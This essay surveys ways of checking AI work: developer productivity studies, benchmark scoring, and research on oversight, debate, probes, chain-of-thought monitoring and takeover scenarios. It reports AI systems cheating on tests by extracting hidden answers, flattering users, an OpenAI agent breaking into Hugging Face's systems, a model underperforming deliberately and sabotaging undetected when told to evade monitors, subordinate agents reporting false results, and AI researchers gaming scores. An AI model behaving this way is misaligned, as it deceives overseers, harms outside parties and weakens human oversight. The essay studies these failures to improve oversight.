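Programmers who work with an AI system every day might be expected to know whether it saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI tools, and they calculated the effect as:

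S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. After doing the work, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but measurements showed that it had increased their time by 19 per cent.

The programmers reported the times themselves, too, but they did so one task after another, and the random assignment supplied a comparison that they could not make from memory. They also believed that AI was helping, so any bias in their reports would probably have made AI look better. Becker and colleagues had recordings of the programmers' screens and analysed 143 hours of them in detail.

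The result applied to experienced programmers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. AI now appeared to save the returning programmers 18 per cent of their time and the new recruits 4 per cent, but neither saving was clearly different from zero. For the returning group, the plausible range ran from taking 38 per cent less time to taking 9 per cent more.

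METR thinks the second experiment probably understates the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15 per cent. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment to be sure of having AI for them, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part. METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more now than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

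Surveys don't require recruiting people to work without AI, but they again rely on what people believe about their own productivity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate display of their data.

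These workers had to estimate how long a month's work would have taken under conditions they had not experienced, whereas an emergency patient asked about a wait only has to remember it. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

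### From written code to software in use

Counting how much code programmers write could reduce a manager's reliance on opinions, but Becker and colleagues point out that AI can make code longer without making it do more, and that programmers can split the same work into more pieces. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, similarly objects that the AI company Anthropic's figures on how many pull requests its engineers complete measure the volume of work, not necessarily productivity.

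Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the customer. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. AI tools had spread so widely that similar programmers who didn't use them were hard to find, so they compared each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week of the previous year.

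AI coding tools had a smaller effect on outputs that were closer to a finished product. Programmers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180 per cent. The number of projects that programmers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and releases of finished versions rose by 30 per cent.

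Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased in any marketplace. A growing share of the new apps attracted almost no users. Measured by commits alone, output would appear to have nearly tripled.

Weak growth in releases does not prove that the AI-written code was bad. Demirer and colleagues explain it mainly by the people who still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two contribute equally to begin with, an assumption made here for simplicity, their model of one stage of production becomes:

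Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the stage's output, A is the code coming into it and H is human effort. All three start at 1. Doubling A raises Y by only 21 per cent. Multiplying A by ten raises Y by 26 per cent, and further increases add almost nothing unless H rises too. An AI system could therefore do its part very well and leave the number of releases almost unchanged.

The marketplace figures are similarly ambiguous. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or customers need longer to find them. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

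Failures are more direct evidence of quality. *Vibe Coding* cites figures on 22,000 programmers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026, individual programmers were still producing more with AI, but bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. Bugs per programmer could have risen because each programmer writes more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain that way, though pull requests may also have become larger.

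### Three scores for the same AI system

Evaluators can also review how an AI system achieved its test results, much as England's auditors checked reported waits against hospital records. METR uses tests to estimate a system's "time horizon". A time horizon of two hours means the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the AI company OpenAI. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored such attempts:

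| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the time horizon is well above 16 hours. Leaving out the four tasks it cheated on gives a rate of 67 per cent, but from only six tasks.

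METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the figure of 11.3 hours, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. All three could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. The re-examination gave good reason to distrust the highest figure, but it did not establish the correct one.

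Tests can also fail correct work by an AI system. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which re-examines a set of programming problems, explains that the tests are often based on one solution and may reject other correct ones. OpenAI has an interest in this finding because its own models are scored on these tests. METR's maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution, though the fault could easily be more common than such a small sample suggests.

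### The withdrawal of a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the usual tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because of the users' favourable reaction.

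OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become too eager to please. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

In this case outside evidence led to a correction within days, whereas it took more than 13 years to get a result from the death records for England's emergency departments. OpenAI was also monitoring its own usage data, so the complaints may not have been the only reason it acted.

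The case also shows what can happen when a developer rewards an outside measure. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had added these ratings to the rewards used in training. It believes this may have contributed to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The trial before release also relied partly on these ratings. In the earlier model of outside measures, c was above zero, because flattery raised both the reward and the measure meant to check it. The testers' unease and the later complaints were better evidence because OpenAI had not trained the model to prevent them.

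Complaints work well for revealing a fault like flattery, which appears in many conversations and is easy to recognise. Rare or hidden faults produce far fewer complaints. If a chatbot gives 10 million answers, 1 in 10,000 of them harms someone, and 1 in 100 of the people harmed complains, the developer receives ten complaints about 1,000 harmful answers and could easily overlook them among all the other messages from users.

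After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery. It also promised to block a release based on testers' judgement, even if trials with users looked good. Following that rule would mean giving up a release that users appear to like, which the company was unwilling to do in April.

### An attack that the victim reported first

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack with software that looks for unusual patterns in its security records. Staff then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not tell which AI model was responsible.

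The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them. According to OpenAI, they compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. It said so publicly on 21 July.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered that its own agent was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports OpenAI's account that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer concerned about its own data, and that an internal monitoring tool raised an alert two days later. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which follows a Reuters report, suggests that OpenAI suspected its own agent only after Hugging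 Face's announcement, and that staff found the evidence in internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The Engadget article dates the companies' first contact to 20 July.

The published dates do not show whether the alert would have come anyway or Hugging Face's announcement prompted the search. In the first case, the announcement may have made little difference to when OpenAI found out. In the second, outside evidence exposed something OpenAI might otherwise have kept missing.

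OpenAI had evidence of its own well before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and it concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The police in Washington, D.C., similarly had logs of changed crime reports that nobody routinely read. Hugging Face had a stronger reason to read its records because its own systems were damaged.

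### Who examines the developers

OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse the attack. Forlini reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. The company gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including their written reasoning, and METR praised this as a precedent for independent investigation. But the period ended six days before OpenAI's internal alert, so the analysis did not cover how the company detected or responded to the attack.

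Payment is less of a problem here than it was for Gujarat's factory audits, where each factory hired and paid its own auditor. METR does not accept payment for assessing the risks of AI models, but companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. An evaluator that depends on a company for access could still hesitate to offend that company.

The company also decides what the evaluator may see. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version it called "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post before publication. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could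 legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Companies had similar control over a wider study of the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence for release. Readers of the public version cannot know whether a company held back something important.

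Some outside reviewers have done more than test finished models. In March 2026 METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. These reviews show that a developer can give outsiders considerable access without a law requiring it, but not that it would do so if it expected a damaging result.

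Two promises from September 2026 could widen such access. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having outside evaluators embedded in their companies, and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary. If a company can choose its auditor, set the auditor's pay and limit what the auditor sees, the arrangement would resemble Gujarat's original scheme.

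Access to internal systems will matter more if AI models get better at hiding misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI had detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that they would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It also counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a good sign. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice at the time. The attack began in a test rather than in ordinary internal use, so it does not directly contradict METR's assessment, but it weakens the reassurance.

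METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The absence of an alarm would then offer little reassurance, as with the monitoring of family doctors. METR argues that outsiders cannot tell whether a model has really improved by testing it only before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

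## AI work that overseers cannot check directly

A company can find out whether AI-written software crashes, but some work people want from AI systems has no result they can observe in time. An overseer may be unable to check such work for any of three reasons.

An overseer may lack the skill to check an AI system's work. If the system writes a 300-page proof in a branch of mathematics that only a few dozen people understand, a manager cannot tell whether the proof is correct, and the specialists might need months to find out. Most people who oversee surgeons could not judge an operation by watching it either, but they can count how many patients die afterwards, while a wrong proof may have no visible consequence.

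The result may come too late to inform the decision. If an AI system predicts how a pension reform will affect poverty in 2050, anyone can check the prediction then, but the government has to decide on the reform now.

Some results would appear only in a situation that nobody should allow. A developer might claim that its new model would do no serious harm even if it controlled a power grid and nobody was watching. Testing this directly would mean giving the model unsupervised control of a grid. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers have to measure something safer, such as the model's answers in tests of honesty, and then judge how much this reveals about the dangerous situation.

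All three reasons can apply to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The argument that a model is safe may be too technical for the managers who approve its release. It may also depend on how the model behaves years later, in conditions the developer cannot safely create.

When overseers cannot check an AI system's work directly, they need substitute signals. As with hospital data, a signal is independent only if the system cannot influence it and it does not share the system's errors.

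### Known answers and planted mistakes

An overseer who cannot judge an AI system's real work can mix in tasks whose correct answers the overseer knows from another source. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) suggests using recent results in string theory that were not in the system's training data. Physicists from other fields would try to reach the same results with the system's help. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether people who miss them on their own can find them with AI assistance.

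A perfect record on such tasks is limited evidence that a system is reliable. A system with a 1 per cent chance of failing each task has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. A system that passes 300 in a row probably has a failure rate below 1 per cent, but it could still fail nearly 100 of the next 10,000 real tasks.

Even that conclusion assumes that the system cannot tell the planted tasks from the real ones. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and never fails those, but fails the others at its usual rate f. The overseer then sees:

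observed failure rate = (1 − r) × f

If f is 10 per cent and r is 90 per cent, the observed rate is only 1 per cent. English hospitals caused a similar error by bringing in extra staff for the weeks when the government measured waiting times. Small mistakes can reveal that a model is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that stores a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name.

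In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed using experts to test the overseers. Non-experts would use an AI system, without expert help, for a task they could not judge themselves, and experts would then check the result. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022 with exam questions and reading-comprehension tests done under time pressure. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered more accurately than the assistant alone or people without it.

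The experts' answers are a good outside measure because the AI system has no part in producing them. But the method needs experts, so it can only test oversight on problems that somebody already understands. An overseer who applies the results to harder problems has to assume that the same oversight methods still work when nobody can check the answers.

### Debate and review by other models

Another proposal, by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. A judge who would miss a false claim may notice it once an opponent points it out. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate.

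Those judges could have understood the text if they had been given it. Someone who does not know string theory lacks the background to understand new work in that field, and Carlsmith doubts that even a huge team of untrained workers could assess such work by listening to AI debates. Debate is also only partly independent of the AI systems, because they supply nearly everything the judge hears. If both debaters believe the same false claim, neither has a reason to challenge it.

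Bowkis and colleagues add that debate suits claims that rest on a chain of deductions, where the judge can examine the one disputed step. The case for releasing a model usually combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and no single step decides it.

Developers can also ask other models to review an AI system's work, and repeating the review many times costs little. Suppose ten reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will miss about one such error in ten million. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all ten will miss about one in ten, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot will not help. Models trained on similar data, or copies of a single model, are likely to share blind spots.

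The same problem arises when an overseer combines studies. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. An overseer who treats them as separate evidence will feel very confident that it is. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, a flaw in that theory undermines all of them.

Human reviewers miss some errors, and training an AI system on their approval can leave mostly those errors behind. Suppose the system's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers notice 80. Training removes 75 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The reports are much better, with only 25 errors, but reviewers notice just 5 of these, so their approval is now a worse guide to the errors that remain.

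### Scoring forecasts

Events are harder to influence than reviewers. One can score a forecast after the event as:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

An AI system that predicts the result of a drug trial usually cannot change that result, so the score is independent. The overseer does not always have to wait for the result. Carlsmith suggests asking about events that happened after the system's training data ends, provided the system cannot look them up.

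A good record on such questions is weak evidence about a forecast for 2050, because the system may be much worse at predicting slow changes than next month's news. It is even weaker evidence about forecasts of rare disasters. If one system puts the chance of a disaster this year at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and no disaster happens, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference is too small for any realistic set of questions to tell the two systems apart.

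Forecasts can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an AI system to predict the results of honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. The system could predict every result correctly even if the tests did not measure honesty.

### Internal measurements and written reasoning

A language model calculates many intermediate numbers as it produces an answer. Researchers can train a simple program, called a "probe", to work out from those numbers whether the model represents a statement as true. A probe does not rely on what the model writes, so it might reveal that the model is giving an answer it represents as false.

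Researchers can train the probe only on statements they already know to be true or false, so they must assume that it still works on statements beyond their own knowledge. Carlsmith also warns that some AI systems might become able to manipulate their internal states. If developers rewarded a model for satisfying the probe, they would create the leaked gaming problem described earlier, in which gaming also improves the outside measure.

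Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating, and it often contains them. But it is the least independent of these signals, because the model being examined writes it. Carlsmith cites research by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning hid the cheating without stopping it.

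On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. OpenAI's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

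Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to hide, so they are evidence of what it can do, not of what it tends to do. OpenAI says that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or worse detection. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If the newer one receives 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80 per cent, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40 per cent. OpenAI's other tests favour less misbehaviour as the explanation, but if the monitor depends on the written reasoning, we cannot tell which is right from the number of flags. OpenAI concludes that developers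 need ways to audit a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

### Two research questions put to AI agents

Research is a useful test of these signals because experts can judge some of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

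An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for AI use and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing and decided that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

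The reviews are a fairly independent check because the agents could not influence the reviewers, who had spent months on the same questions. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the agents'. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews and much of the agents' work so others can judge.

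Anonymous conference review would have avoided some of this bias, but it is a noisy measure. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each of 20 poor papers has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 88 per cent.

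The agents' own AI reviewer recommended rejection in every round of revision and raised many of the points that the experts later made, but it mostly returned a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts'. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their approach, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

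Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. A simple known-answer task would have been to give the reviewers the original authors' papers as well, with the names removed.

Two papers are a very small sample. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, showed many of the same weaknesses, but newer models may do better. The agents do not seem to have tried to deceive anyone. Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' records and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. In five cases a subordinate agent reported false results, and the main agent caught all of them. The work failed because of poor judgement, which experts could recognise but a test score would probably not have revealed.

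### Automated researchers with a score to raise

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor.

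For each problem, three to five public tests measured success. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

If a model answered honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method closed half of the gap (0.3 ÷ 0.6). Chen and colleagues then combined the scores from the n tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one test, 0.6 on another and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of zero. The automated researchers therefore could not succeed by training the model for one test and neglecting the rest. They also had to keep the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions from falling significantly.

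These public tests were targets. The automated researchers never saw the test questions, but they knew which tests counted and received a score after every attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore used other checks as well:

| Check | Could the automated researchers aim at it? | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public tests | Yes | Ranking the methods |
| One hidden test | No | Choosing among the leading methods |
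| Petri, a program that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behaviour | No | Final test |
| The same method on a larger model | No | Final test |

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. In the Petri audits, the chosen method did better than no training in almost every comparison, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large. When the automated researchers had only one public test to optimise, the improvement did not carry over. Similarly, drilling pupils for Kentucky's state test did little for their reading on the national test.

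The hidden test and the audits are good evidence that the methods did more than exploit the public tests. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures are only proxies for how a model would behave in ordinary use, and that they did not examine whether the gains survive extensive further training. The approach also cannot deal with misbehaviour that nobody has yet thought to measure.

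The checks for cheating are less independent than the checks for success. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before each attempt and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Others built training data that imitated a test or disguised a forbidden plan. The count would miss cheating that the model is bad at recognising. Chen and colleagues add that the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

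In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, this time to optimise the Petri score itself. In about 60 hours it reached 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent that the released version scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. The improvement may be real, but Petri could no longer serve as an independent check on it because it had become the target.

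The study also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed one. The comparison favored the automated method, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning method was selected as the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues regard the result as evidence that AI systems can supply many promising methods for people to refine. If so, a lack of trustworthy checks will limit progress more than a lack of ideas.

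### How outside checks could stop informing

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described how AI systems could gradually make outside checks useless. His *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which is not always what they want. One of its examples, familiar from New York and Washington, is that reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. A police force has limited ways to reduce reported crime, but a capable AI system could search through far more.

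Measuring more is an obvious remedy, but it can fail if people also train AI systems on the new measures. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes this happening even though people respond fairly competently. They install more sensors, pay for expensive audits and use AI systems to look for problems in one another's work. Each improvement helps for a while, until the systems learn to do well on the new measures too. Eventually the systems can make every sensor give misleading readings, and people cannot tell whether the world is going well or only appears to be.

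In the earlier model, c starts at zero for each new outside measure and rises once developers begin to reward that measure. This happened on a small scale with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. Christiano's story requires the same rise in every measure that matters, including ones as hard to influence as a register of deaths.

The story also has to explain why no AI inspector exposes the deception, since people would presumably reward one that did. It assumes the harmful plans are so complicated that people would not recognise them as harmful even after an honest explanation. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gives one reason this might happen. People who deploy an AI system now usually have to understand the field it works in, but they could come to leave that understanding to AI systems too.

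Christiano does not present the 2021 story as his main prediction. He writes that alignment is harder and the outcome worse in the story than he expects, and he thinks society would probably handle AI less competently than the story depicts. The story is better evidence of how outside checks could fail than of how likely they are to fail.

### From research that people can test to research they cannot

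Carlsmith is more hopeful. He distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of the professors who wrote it and the experts who reviewed it. The two kinds of evidence depend on each other. A suspect's detailed and consistent alibi is a reason to believe him, but only because most people could not invent one so good.

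Carlsmith then divides research into three kinds by how people can judge it. Some work can be judged by whether a number goes up or down, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. In ordinary science, researchers test ideas by experiment or check them with mathematics. In "conceptual" research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people mostly have to think and argue, and they often still disagree. Alignment research includes all three kinds, and Carlsmith is most worried about the conceptual part.

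He proposes automating the experimental part first. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, probes and other forms of oversight, and people could judge those experiments by their results. The best methods would then help people judge conceptual work. Researchers could also study how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If a model trained on physics problems of difficulty 1 does well on difficulty 2, that is some evidence about how it will do on difficulty 3, where nobody can mark the answers.

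Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm the last step. Experiments took decades to correct physicists' belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". Developers may not get a second chance if a mistaken safety assessment leads them to release a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone, because reviewers would approve research with errors that neither they nor the AI systems could see.

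Carlsmith expects commercial incentives to help somewhat, because companies that want AI to do biology or business strategy also need to judge work that has no simple score, and will pay to solve the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* replies that work on making AI more capable will keep an advantage, because developers can ultimately judge it by revenue but can judge alignment only by fallible human opinion. Carlsmith concedes part of this, since a developer who fails to build a more capable model usually loses only time and money and can try again.

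Carlsmith's argument becomes much weaker if an AI system is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. Such a system could behave well on every task that people can check and badly on the rest. He therefore treats detecting and preventing scheming as an especially important part of the work.

### What an overseer can do with a model but not with a hospital

Propper and colleagues had to use Scotland for comparison because nobody could rerun the early 2000s in England without waiting-time targets. An AI developer, however, can give the same task to thousands of copies of a model and change one detail, such as whether the instructions mention that somebody will check the work. If the model cheats 1 per cent of the time when it expects a check and 2 per cent when it does not, the same rates as in the burglary example, about 2,300 runs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.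 For short tasks, that might take a day.

The experiment would work only if the copies believed the instructions. A model that suspected a test in both versions would behave equally well in each, and the developer would wrongly conclude that checking made no difference.

Developers can also record everything a model writes and does. Chen and colleagues could search all 1,601 attempts for cheating, whereas England's auditors had to sample a hospital's files. These records are far too long for people to read in full, so other models do most of the reading. Outside auditors see only the records that the developer chooses to share.

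In other ways a hospital is easier to oversee than an AI model. Hospital staff differ in character, and some will refuse to falsify records or will tell a reporter about colleagues who do. Copies of a model are much more alike, so if one overlooks or hides a problem, the others may well do the same. Hospital staff also learn an auditor's habits slowly, but once training has taught a model to recognise planted tasks, every copy can recognise them.

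Carlsmith's plan depends on AI systems behaving much the same whether or not people can check their work. It also requires a period in which AI systems are good enough to do the research but not yet able to mislead the people who test them, and developers who will take the time to act on what they learn. Christiano's story requires that AI systems can influence every check that matters and that smaller failures don't provide enough warning first. Bowkis and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that one serious error can survive every review and cause great harm before anyone corrects it.

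Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose telling an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a separate team tries to find them with AI help. Because the experimenters would know every planted error, they could count how many the team missed and see which review methods worked best. The count would not include the kinds of error that neither people nor AI systems would think to plant.
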